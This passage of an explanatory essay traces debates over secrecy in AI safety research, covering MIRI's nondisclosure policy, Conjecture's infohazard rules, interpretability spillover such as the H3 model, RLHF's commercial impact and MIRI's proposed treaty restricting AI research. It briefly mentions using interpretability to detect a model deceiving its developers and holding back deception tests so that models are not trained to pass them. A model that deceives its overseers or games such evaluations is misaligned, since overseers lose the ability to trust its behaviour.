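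Earlier in the project he would have put the first figure at 45%, which makes the results about 7% and 22.5%. A decision about secrecy should depend on the extra risk from talking, which is the difference between the careful and open cases. The last row of the table uses an invented figure of 1% because Kwa said it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in questions like this.

| Chance that the mindset helps capabilities | Risk if careful | Risk if talking widely | Extra risk from talking |
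|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (Kwa's earlier view) | 6.75% | 22.5% | 15.75 points |
| 15% (Kwa's view in 2023) | 2.25% | 7.5% | 5.25 points |
| 1% (for comparison) | 0.15% | 0.5% | 0.35 points |

Suppose the harm from such a leak would be 100 units. On Kwa's earlier view, talking widely would be worthwhile only if it brought more than 15.75 units of benefit. On his later view the threshold would be 5.25 units, and at 1% it would be 0.35. The highest threshold is 45 times the lowest, and nobody could show which estimate was right. Kwa could not settle on a comparison class for the first figure and suggested starting from how often ways of thinking pass from small fields to large ones. Soares trusted his own judgement more than any argument the team could make for it, and Kwa thought this had distorted their discussions.

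Kwa took the idea seriously because MIRI had already invented logical induction and new theories of rational choice, and many of the team felt they had learned a lot. That is some evidence that the mindset produces original theory, but weaker evidence that it would help anyone build more powerful AI, since machine learning researchers had found no use for logical induction.

He also explained why even a modest risk had worried the team. If the danger came from Soares's mindset rather than the team's results, it would be the same whether or not the team succeeded. Suppose an inexperienced team has a 1% chance of a major success in alignment, and sharing its ideas has a 15% chance of greatly helping capabilities. For the work to be worthwhile, success would have to do at least 15 times as much good as the help to capabilities did harm. The argument is valid, but a year without impressive results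 is a reason to lower the 15%, and Kwa did so. Still, a team of beginners could have failed even with a powerful way of thinking.

Soares replied that people were misreading his confidence. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he worked on them, but he wasn't confident that any of them would work. "Most ideas don't work!" he wrote. He referred to *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a LessWrong post about ideas that are either false or dangerous. The post argues that people have reason to keep such an idea private whether or not it is true, because a true one would do harm and spreading a false one has little benefit.

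This makes Soares's caution easier to understand, but it leaves out that other people may explain why a doubtful idea is false, which is the main benefit of showing it to them. The team benefited in this way when it talked with Shlegeris.

Kwa suggested starting in public and going private once the work produced impressive results, since a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. A reader objected that people could still work out the later results from the earlier publications. Kwa answered that machine learning researchers don't pursue everything they could deduce in theory. He thought it mattered more to hold back the first paper with impressive results, because that was the one that would attract attention. He admitted that a mindset would be harder to contain this way than a specific finding. His proposal suits a project like this one, which produced many small questions and no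 breakthrough, but someone on the team would have to recognise an impressive result before publishing it.

### Abram Demski's case for working in public

Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, lost his job in 2024 when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team as part of its shift to policy work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that working there had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He planned to write more on public forums, perhaps publish academic papers, and let anyone listen to more of his research calls.

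Demski gave two reasons besides fatigue. One was that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, which he thought slowed it down significantly. He acknowledged that some people at MIRI disagreed, and Soares had predicted in 2018 that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research. Neither offered measurements. Demski knew by then how the main project had turned out, but he had also just lost his job, which may have made him judge MIRI's methods more harshly.

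Demski's other reason was that he couldn't see how secret work would affect the world. People at MIRI had assumed that if they found something good enough, "something would happen", but he never learned what. MIRI did not build frontier AI systems, so a secret method for aligning them would have helped only if someone passed it to a developer, and the 2018 announcement included no arrangement for that. Demski admitted that explaining how public work will help is also hard, but other people can at least use a published idea without the researchers planning for it.

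He objected to secrecy as a general way of working but still thought that some work should be secret, roughly the work that would make AI dangerously capable. He found the line between capabilities and safety hard to draw. His position was much closer to the rule Hubinger followed at MIRI than to the institute's default.

### Whether secrecy caused the failure

MIRI's failure by itself is weak evidence about whether secrecy harmed its research, because ambitious research usually fails whether or not it is secret. Suppose a project like MIRI's has a 10% chance of success if it is public, and that secrecy either halves this chance or has no effect. The secret project would fail 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should, after seeing the project fail, raise the probability that secrecy was harmful from 50% to only about 51%.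 Learning more requires looking at how the work failed.

The problem may simply have been too hard. MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment work had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". If that was also true of public research, openness was not enough to solve the problem. MIRI's own public programme, which shared an institution and some staff with the secret one, produced ideas that other researchers could discuss, but it didn't solve alignment either. Kwa, too, thought that keeping an agent reliably directed at a goal while it reflects on its own thinking might be intractable.

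Inexperience explains much of what happened to Kwa's team. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and no one else had more than a year and a half of research experience. The team looked into older, rule-based AI and wrote its own version of a standard logic solver, but Kwa regretted not reading more of the modern research that grew out of it. Secrecy did not prevent the team from reading other people's papers. Inexperience explains the failure of the 2017 project less well, because Soares and Yudkowsky had worked on these problems for years, although many of their engineers were new to them.

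Both projects got poor feedback, only partly because of secrecy. Soares rarely met Kwa's team because he had been reluctant to mentor it. He recalled that Hebbar had asked for his help and that the two settled for occasional attention. Barnett said the team often lost months on work that Soares did not find promising. For the 2017 project, Soares had offered recruits compiler checks and proofs as signs of progress. These can show that a program is consistent, but not that it brings anyone closer to safe AI. An engineering team can build working software for years on a mistaken plan, and MIRI later called the research of 2017 to 2020 "engineering-heavy".

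Kwa compared his team with researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who also began with two ideas that seemed to conflict: theorems show that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour alone, yet people infer one another's goals all the time. The Berkeley group moved fairly quickly to computer science theory and experiments, but Kwa's team never got that far. He guessed that the Berkeley problem was simpler. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. He added that the Berkeley research "didn't go anywhere" in the end.

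The 2017 project may have failed because deep learning succeeded, regardless of the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent while large companies were rapidly improving systems trained that way. The alternative would have had to become practical before those companies reached AGI, and every advance in deep learning left less time and made the existing method harder to compete with. This fits Soares's remark about working to a deadline. If so, a faster public project might also have failed, unless openness had attracted many more people to the work.

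Better evidence would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Secrecy kept out useful criticism | Experts who read the project's early notes quickly find a serious flaw that MIRI took years to notice |
| The problem is too hard | Several open, experienced groups try similar approaches and fail at the same point |
| The researchers lacked experience | A more experienced team makes progress from the same notes under the same secrecy |
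| Feedback inside MIRI was poor | Staff records show that someone raised the decisive objection long before the leaders acted on it |
| Deep learning advanced too quickly | The methods worked on small problems and were improving, but too slowly to compete |

Most of these tests require the notes, code or internal messages from the 2017 project. MIRI could show these to a few trusted reviewers, who could report which explanation fits best without revealing the ideas. Until then, all three of Soares's causes remain possible.

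Secrecy probably prolonged the project for at least one member of Kwa's team. Shlegeris's criticisms were available outside the information bubble, and Kwa said that hearing them sooner would have changed what he did. This doesn't show that the team would have succeeded without secrecy. Kwa thought full access to Soares's ideas would probably have made the project more successful, but he wasn't sure. Secrecy may well have delayed the discovery that the 2017 project was failing too, but there is no comparable testimony from a participant.

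### Claims of insight that nobody can check

The failure also raised the question of how much outsiders should trust people who say they have dangerous knowledge. Jessica Taylor, who had described MIRI's internal secrecy in 2021, said in an online chat she later posted on LessWrong that Soares and Yudkowsky had once believed they personally had some of the insights needed for AGI. Because they considered these insights too dangerous to share, nobody could check them, and from the outside it looked like "a lot of nothing". Another participant in the chat called this a shocking failure of rationality.

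A commenter defended the secrecy, arguing that people who discover plausible steps towards a system that could end the world shouldn't publish them just to prove their competence. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had shown in his public writing that he understood the alignment problem, and donors had then given him something like academic tenure. The commenter thought this was the next best thing to showing people the dangerous work. But donors could fund a person's secret research without taking that person's advice on other matters, particularly advice that depended on the research. This answers part of the objection, because donors can bet on a researcher's ability without everyone else having to accept conclusions they can't examine.

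A reply suggested three ways to give evidence of a secret without revealing it. The holder could demonstrate what the secret makes possible, let a third party evaluate it in confidence, or do public work that is impressive in the same way. A demonstration is risky in AI because it may give away the most important part of the secret. Public work is safer, and logical induction persuaded some people that MIRI could do original mathematics, but it was not evidence that MIRI could find a replacement for gradient descent. Confidential review would have tested the secret directly, but it would have required trusting a few more people to keep it.

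According to the same reply, many AI researchers say they have important secrets, and some of them have impressive achievements, but none of those achievements comes close to what building AGI would require. Outsiders should therefore assume that a given researcher's secrets are almost certainly not enough to produce AGI unless there is specific evidence that they are. The researcher may still have good reason not to publish an idea with a 1% chance of being dangerous, even though other people shouldn't rely on an idea that has a 99% chance of not being dangerous.

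A commenter on Kwa's account applied the same standard to Soares and Yudkowsky, arguing that outsiders should credit them with dangerous insight only as far as they could detect it in the pair's public writing or hear of it from people they trusted who had worked closely with them. The commenter thought the two could reasonably ask close colleagues for confidentiality, and anyone who found the rules too burdensome could decline, but had heard that the rules were fairly paralysing for some people. By then Kwa had worked under Soares for a year, and he had become less worried about the ideas getting out.

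## Other organisations' rules and the dispute over publishing safety research, 2022 and 2023

Kwa and his teammates at MIRI were never quite sure who could approve sharing an idea. Conjecture had settled this for its own staff in July 2022, two months before Kwa's team began. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers employees, interns and collaborators, and names the person who decides.

### Conjecture's policy as a working procedure

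Conjecture classifies its projects as secret, private or public. A secret project has an exact list of people who may know about it. A private project is open to one or more groups whose membership can be vague, such as the company's staff or part of the alignment community. Anyone may know about a public project. Conjecture told its staff to use the private category sparingly, because the other two are clearer.

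Every secret or private project needs an access document, which lists who knows about the project and which facts the members have agreed to share more widely. These "whitelisted" facts then count as private. A coordinator has access to every secret and private project and settles disputes. In 2022 the coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive.

Suppose an engineer at Conjecture is studying how a language model stores facts and finds that skipping part of the computation during training cuts training time by a fifth without making the model worse. The policy applies even though she only wanted to understand the model, because a new technique for training networks faster is one of Conjecture's five examples of a presumptive hazard.

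She asks Leahy to make the work a secret project, and he agrees unless he can justify a refusal. He and the project lead then establish what information the project covers, where it already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should know. Her notes and code go into a folder that only people on the list can open. From then on, she and her collaborators discuss the details aloud where possible instead of writing them down.

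Members of a secret project may tell colleagues that they are working on one, but nothing more. Before they share even a seemingly harmless detail with the rest of the company, such as where the model stores its facts, everyone who knows the secret must agree and record this in the access document. A member who is unsure whether a fact belongs to the secret asks the project lead or Leahy. To bring in a specialist, a member consults the project lead and tells the other members, any of whom can object. If anyone objects, Leahy decides, and he can veto the newcomer even if nobody objects.

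Publishing the technique is much harder. The members and Leahy must all agree to move it from secret to private. To make it public, the members must all agree again, consult trusted outsiders and get strong majority approval. One cautious member can therefore keep it unpublished indefinitely. If the engineer leaks it on purpose, Conjecture dismisses her, though it promised leniency for honest mistakes.

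Conjecture's rules also cover techniques that are already in the literature. In two of its examples, staff should not let outsiders learn that the company uses a published method to train networks faster, or is interested in doing so. In Bostrom's terms this is an attention hazard, because the news might make other developers look at the method again.

Under Conjecture's policy, any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress begins as a secret, even if nobody asks for secrecy. This is close to MIRI's default, but Soares wanted MIRI's staff to discuss ideas freely with one another, whereas Conjecture also kept information from colleagues who did not need it. Telling fewer people makes leaks less likely. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, five people have a 77% chance of all keeping it, compared with 21% for the 30 people in Conjecture's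 calculation. But this restriction also gives up much of the free discussion that MIRI had hoped to gain from secrecy. An early reader of the policy also worried that a busy coordinator would take so long to approve new members that projects would finish months late.

Conjecture was more explicit than MIRI about how to release a result, specifying who decides and whose agreement they need. It planned quarterly reviews of its rules, access lists and whitelisted facts, but set no date for reconsidering what it had withheld.

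Another reader objected that Conjecture had explained how to guard a secret but had said little about how to recognise one. The objection is fair, because all five examples concern faster training, and the engineer's case is easy only because it matches one of them. If she had found a better theory of how models store facts, with no immediate use, she would have had only the default to go by. But recognising dangerous insights in advance is the hardest part of the problem, and MIRI had given up on it when it decided that nobody could do it reliably.

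Conjecture still had the policy on its website in September 2025. This suggests it had not abandoned the rules, but doesn't show how often anyone applied them.

### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that the impact of AI might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could begin within a decade. Anthropic builds advanced models, so it produces capability insights on purpose as well as by accident.

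Anthropic considered each release separately and did not treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit (*B*) against the risk of speeding up capabilities (*p* × *q* × *H*), and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. It did not keep unclear results secret by default. Anthropic published much less about its procedure than Conjecture did, so outsiders could not tell how often a review stopped a paper.

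Some people in the field also understood Anthropic to have said it would not publish capabilities research. A company can easily keep such a promise because it already has commercial reasons to hide its training methods.

A company can also speed up AI without publishing anything. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the company's statement, a commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front on capabilities so that its research remained relevant, but not at the very front, where it would make the race worse. The commenter thought Claude already looked like an advance on other publicly available models.

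Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, and subsequent models as advancing the frontier, and by 2026 it was competing for the lead. One critic accused its leaders of having given early investors and staff a different impression of its plans. Anthropic's products have probably affected the pace of AI far more than its decisions about publishing papers, because a strong product shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to spend more.

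### Whether to close interpretability research

Anthropic published some of the best-known early work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a trained model carry out particular computations, and how. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect when a model is deceiving its developers, but the same understanding might also help someone build a better model.

Soares had long publicly supported interpretability research, but in 2023 he argued that it should not necessarily stay open indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought closing it would hinder its growth. However, he expected that if interpretability succeeded well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would produce serious capability improvements first, so researchers would have to start working privately before the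 safety benefits arrived. He added that people who want AI insights kept quiet should worry about open capabilities research long before they worry about interpretability.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, concluded that there was no general answer. They considered several ways the research might help capabilities. A change that makes a network easier to understand might also make it more capable, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might give capabilities researchers an idea to build on, and the researchers behind two recent papers had confirmed that Anthropic's work motivated theirs. With better tools, developers might also see sooner whether a model had learned what they wanted, and so try more ideas in the same time.

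They weigh this against the benefits of publishing. Solving alignment probably requires many people to combine their work, and newcomers rarely see documents that circulate among a few friends. Researchers who expect readers also take more care over their results.

Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to match the audience to the risk. A researcher can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on an alignment forum, put it on a public preprint server or submit it to a conference. Each step reaches more readers, but a smaller share of them care about alignment. A basic discovery about how networks work should go to a few trusted people first, while another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. They told beginners not to worry much, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to be dangerous.

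They also argued that it makes sense to hold back some tests for deception, because developers may train models to pass the published ones. This reason for secrecy has little to do with capability insights.

Despite their dispute, Soares, Hobbhahn and Chan all expected the interpretability work that was most useful for alignment to be useful for capabilities too. On that view, the lack of harm so far is not very reassuring, since it may only mean that the tools are still weak. Lucius Bushnaq, one of several researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought alignment probably required understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that was roughly as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. He expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements.

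Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave more weight to secrecy's effect on the field. He wanted a large field that included academics outside the alignment community, and he thought that tracking every indirect effect on capabilities would paralyse people. He also thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should usually have worked on something else. Stephen Casper agreed with this, and noted that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them worse at their tasks. For such methods *p* is small, so the case for publishing them is strong.

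Choosing safer projects helps only if researchers can foresee which ones are dangerous. A commenter on the same post argued that researchers in any field should consider withholding a particular result if they strongly suspect it would advance capabilities, but that interpretability research as such called for no special caution.

When Alignment Forum users discussed *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one participant admired Anthropic's work on transformers, the design behind most large language models, but thought publishing it had been quite harmful. They argued that it had inspired attempts to build better designs, and that far more people work on capabilities than on understanding models. Another participant replied that such work could draw many researchers into alignment-relevant interpretability, which would be a huge benefit. The first participant preferred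 to recruit people through invitation-only workshops.

Nobody had a working example of the middle option, sharing research among trusted people at several organisations. When asked how it would work, the critic could suggest nothing better than keeping results within a single research group. Soares favoured a large community whose members shared results freely with each other and committed not to use them for capabilities, but he wrote that creating one would take "magic coordination powers".

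### The H3 language model

The clearest case of interpretability helping capabilities is H3, a language-model design that Fu, Dao and colleagues based partly on Anthropic's findings (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). In a later discussion, *Interpretability externalities case study*, Chan recalled that concern about H3 was one reason he and Hobbhahn wrote their post.

A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the tokens before it. If the text is twice as long, attention has to make about four times as many comparisons. A state space model reads the text in order instead and carries forward a running summary, *x*:

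*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *Cx*ᵢ + *Du*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *y*ᵢ is the output, and training sets the numbers in *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The computation needed to process a text grows only a little faster than the text's length, but in 2022 these models predicted text noticeably worse than transformers.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues used a task based on Anthropic's study of induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. In the task, a special symbol appears within a string of letters and again at the end, and the model should answer with the letter that followed it the first time. A small model with attention was right every time. Two existing kinds of state space model, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%.

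Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities, recalling a token that followed a particular event and comparing tokens at different points in the text. They designed H3 to supply both. In its simplest form, H3 computes

*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformed copies of the input and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. SSM_shift is a state space model that holds the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is one that can remember something for the rest of the text. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". When the 3 arrives, the short memory still holds the "a", so the first multiplication lets the 3 into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by *Q* lets the 3 out as the answer. H3 scored 100% on the induction task.

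It also did much better on real text. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, so lower is better. All the models had the same training and around 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Model | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
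| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues wrote that research into the mechanisms behind large language models had "informed the design of H3" and their choice of test tasks. The spillover took less than a year. Anthropic published the induction heads study in 2022, and the H3 paper followed that December. MIRI had thought that people might need five or ten years to see where an insight led.

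It is less clear how much the insight contributed. Used alone, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points, but the models that beat the transformer were hybrids that kept two attention layers. Among the hybrids, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces was only 0.2 points, so the attention layers closed most of the gap between the two. A pure H3 model also averaged 40.4% on a set of language-understanding tasks, against about 50% for two transformers of the same size and 53.9% for the H3 hybrid.

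Interpretability was also only one of several sources for the design. Fu and colleagues took a second test task from a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, and said that earlier alternatives to attention had inspired parts of the design. FlashConv, the algorithm that let them scale the hybrid to 2.7 billion parameters, came from work on efficient computing. At that size the hybrid still had lower perplexity than a comparable transformer. At 1.3 billion parameters it generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer.

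Chan thought H3 should hardly change anyone's mind. As far as he knew, no capability gain credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew larger. A later survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), makes H3 look a little more important. It describes H3 as the first model to close most of the gap between state space models and attention in language modelling, and FlashConv as a direct predecessor of later software for such models. Influence within one family of designs is still much less than an improvement to the strongest AI systems.

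*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on Stanford University's website, defends interpretability by crediting the study of attention, including loosely structured analysis, with many fundamental improvements to models. It also calls on researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. Soares would see those improvements as a reason to keep more interpretability research unpublished.

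One participant in the H3 discussion wanted researchers to publish work aimed at a specific alignment problem, such as understanding a model's values, and to be warier of general exploration like Anthropic's. The participant reasoned that targeted work, if useful at all, will probably be useful for alignment. Another participant answered that general exploration is more likely to help with problems nobody yet knows about.

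### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a different kind of alignment research, had much larger commercial consequences. Developers have people judge a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, as a first step towards harder alignment techniques. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

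Christiano (2023) defended research on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought researchers could learn more about RLHF's deeper failures by building and studying it than by arguing about it, and that other people would have developed it once it became commercially important. He also thought holding it back might have made later progress more abrupt, because companies would have underestimated their systems for longer and then rushed to catch up. A rush would leave less time with systems that are close to dangerous, and he thought most useful safety work needs that time.

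In a footnote he added much later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his involvement in RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Christiano was estimating the effect of his own work, and he accepted that there was room for debate in both directions.

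Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought RLHF had done far more. Before the footnote existed, he argued that RLHF was roughly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was an easily accessible assistant and because people had not realised how good language models already were. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

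Habryka and Christiano moved closer together when they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Christiano estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF alone. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own contribution, so the two estimates are closer than they first look.

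They could not test their main disagreement, which was whether simpler training would have worked as well as RLHF. Early in 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. He took this as evidence that RLHF had no adequate substitute. But he was relying on somebody's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and others thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot poorly.

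OpenAI both developed RLHF and built ChatGPT, so it could still have released the product if it had kept every paper on the method internal. Secrecy might have slowed rivals who wanted to copy ChatGPT, but none of the estimates measures that. The case is therefore better evidence about which safety research to do inside a company that sells AI than about whether to publish it. A participant who had worked in the area thought the best argument against the early work was that the techniques meant to follow RLHF needed much larger models than expected, so researchers could have waited.

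### Objections to withholding safety research

*My Mental Model of Infohazards*, a post by someone who rejects the usual approach to information hazards, argues that secrets always leak eventually and that the number of people who know something is stable only at zero, one or everybody. On this view, a secret within a small group gives its members an advantage without making anyone safer, and a person who learns of one should tell the government and then publish it. A reviewer found some of the reasoning faulty but agreed that responsible disclosure seemed better than telling nobody or telling everyone at once.

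Secrecy can be worthwhile even if it is temporary. If withholding an idea gives alignment researchers two more years to work, they still have had that time if the idea leaks in the third year. The post also assumes that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works. That is plausible for a software flaw, which people can fix once they hear about it, but much less plausible for a cheaper way to train powerful AI, because knowing the method doesn't protect anyone from the people who use it.

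Another objection to secrecy is that somebody else will soon find the same idea. Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF, and it also applies to H3. The second task that exposed the weakness of state space models had been in the literature since 2016, so other researchers might well have identified the problem without Anthropic. But rediscovery also limits the benefit of publishing. If capabilities researchers would reach an idea within a year, alignment researchers might too, and publishing it would then save them at most a year.

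Often, though, the two groups are not equally able to rediscover withheld results. A large company has the staff and computers to repeat them, and it can read everything that safety researchers publish. An independent safety researcher cannot see the company's unpublished models or the private work of closed safety groups, and so may study an outdated design or spend a year on a problem that somebody has already solved. This is probably the most serious objection to withholding *alignment* results, because the secrecy does the most harm to the people it is supposed to help.

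One remedy proposed in 2023, similar to Soares's network, would let outside researchers read a laboratory's private work if they signed a confidentiality agreement and accepted limits on what they could publish. The proposer doubted that many would join, because academics need publications and there are few independent researchers. Each new member would also increase the risk of a leak.

Critics of secrecy also point out that very few insights matter. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow, so a typical interpretability finding is unlikely to speed up anything important. Hobbhahn and Chan accepted this but argued for caution, because a few publishing decisions will then account for most of the effect. Suppose one finding in 200 would do serious harm. A group that publishes 50 findings has a 78% chance of causing no serious harm, so a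 clean record would be very weak evidence that its next finding is safe to publish.

A selective rule would hide fewer harmless findings, but somebody would have to recognise the rare harmful one before publishing it. Hobbhahn and Chan's example was the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer. The paper presented it as a better method for tasks such as machine translation, so a reviewer looking for steps towards AGI could easily have approved publication.

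## From voluntary secrecy to proposed legal limits, 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy work and public communication would probably take priority over its research. It had kept most of its results private for five years, but now wanted to reach as many people as possible. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said MIRI would press major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better. MIRI kept some alignment research going but closed its Agent Foundations team that year.

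### Why MIRI turned to governments

Bourgon wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem demanded. He thought most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming the hardest parts away. MIRI had lost most of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time.

MIRI had also become slightly more hopeful about politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic later signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. One colleague disagreed, arguing that MIRI's advantage lay in research and that regulators and laboratories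 lacked solid technical evidence about the risk.

Another of MIRI's reasons weakened its case for secrecy. After seeing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some staff thought it more plausible that people could build AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. Hiding ideas can't delay AGI if no ideas are missing, and if one or two are, nothing suggested that MIRI's theories would supply them. Soares had already accepted that new theory was less dangerous if AGI was near, and in a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

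### What MIRI told a prospective donor

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, hoping to raise $6 million. It had spent about $7.1 million that year. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending for the past several years. The reader understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work as hazardous, and thought this might be a reasonable way to approach a few large donors but a poor way to raise money from the public. Even for a project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could say roughly what kind of work it was, how many hours it took, whether it was still running and whether it had any effect.

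A MIRI employee replied that people somewhat overestimated how much the institute had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. MIRI had closed its research by default for that reason years earlier, but it had other reasons for not publishing full lists of outputs and costs. It wanted to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying each in detail. It therefore wanted donors who would back its general approach, and the employee said that those who wanted to pay for a specific, known product should give it less.

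The reader was only partly satisfied, and pointed out that other charities that often change direction still have to answer such questions. When asked which projects had succeeded, the employee named Agent Foundations and MIRI's 2025 book. They gave no project costs, explaining that MIRI usually decided whether something was worth doing before looking for the money.

This was one employee's opinion, but it separates two kinds of secrecy that outsiders had found hard to tell apart. Fear of spreading capability insights explains why MIRI would hide a method, but not why it would hide how many hours the work took, since that figure wouldn't help anyone build AI. MIRI could have published such figures from 2018 onwards at almost no risk, and they would have resolved some of the doubts among Larks and other donors.

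### The research that governments would restrict

Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if anybody built it with methods like today's. In the book's online supplement, they call research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity" and argue for making such research illegal.

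The book's website also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers released a revised version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under their proposal, the United States and China would make the agreement first and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explained the proposal to a wider audience in May 2026, and the paper was republished in conference proceedings that July.

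Most of the agreement concerns computing power, because inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas. The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It also limits the number of chips, measured in units of the H100, a specialised AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors approve and monitor it |
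| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a job that needs 16 H100s today would need about five next year, two the year after, and one after two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so an ordinary computer could do the same job one or two years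 after that. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes to enforce the original limit.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, and they fear that a similar advance could undermine the agreement with little warning. A different kind of AI might need far less computing power from the start. MIRI, which in 2018 had worried that an insight might bring AGI sooner, now also worried that one might make AGI impossible to police.

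The November draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for training AI on scattered computers outside monitored facilities
- new ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the office review it. Prohibited work would be illegal, and member countries could not fund, teach or publish it.

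The September draft restricted any improvement to the methods behind the most advanced models, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November version is narrower, applying only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It explicitly permits work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

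Every member country would send a representative to the office, but the United States and China could veto its decisions. Each country would also need its own agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports from anyone who made a restricted discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Under the September draft, these researchers' whereabouts would also have been monitored.

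Scher and colleagues think this could work because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think only a few hundred are critical. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

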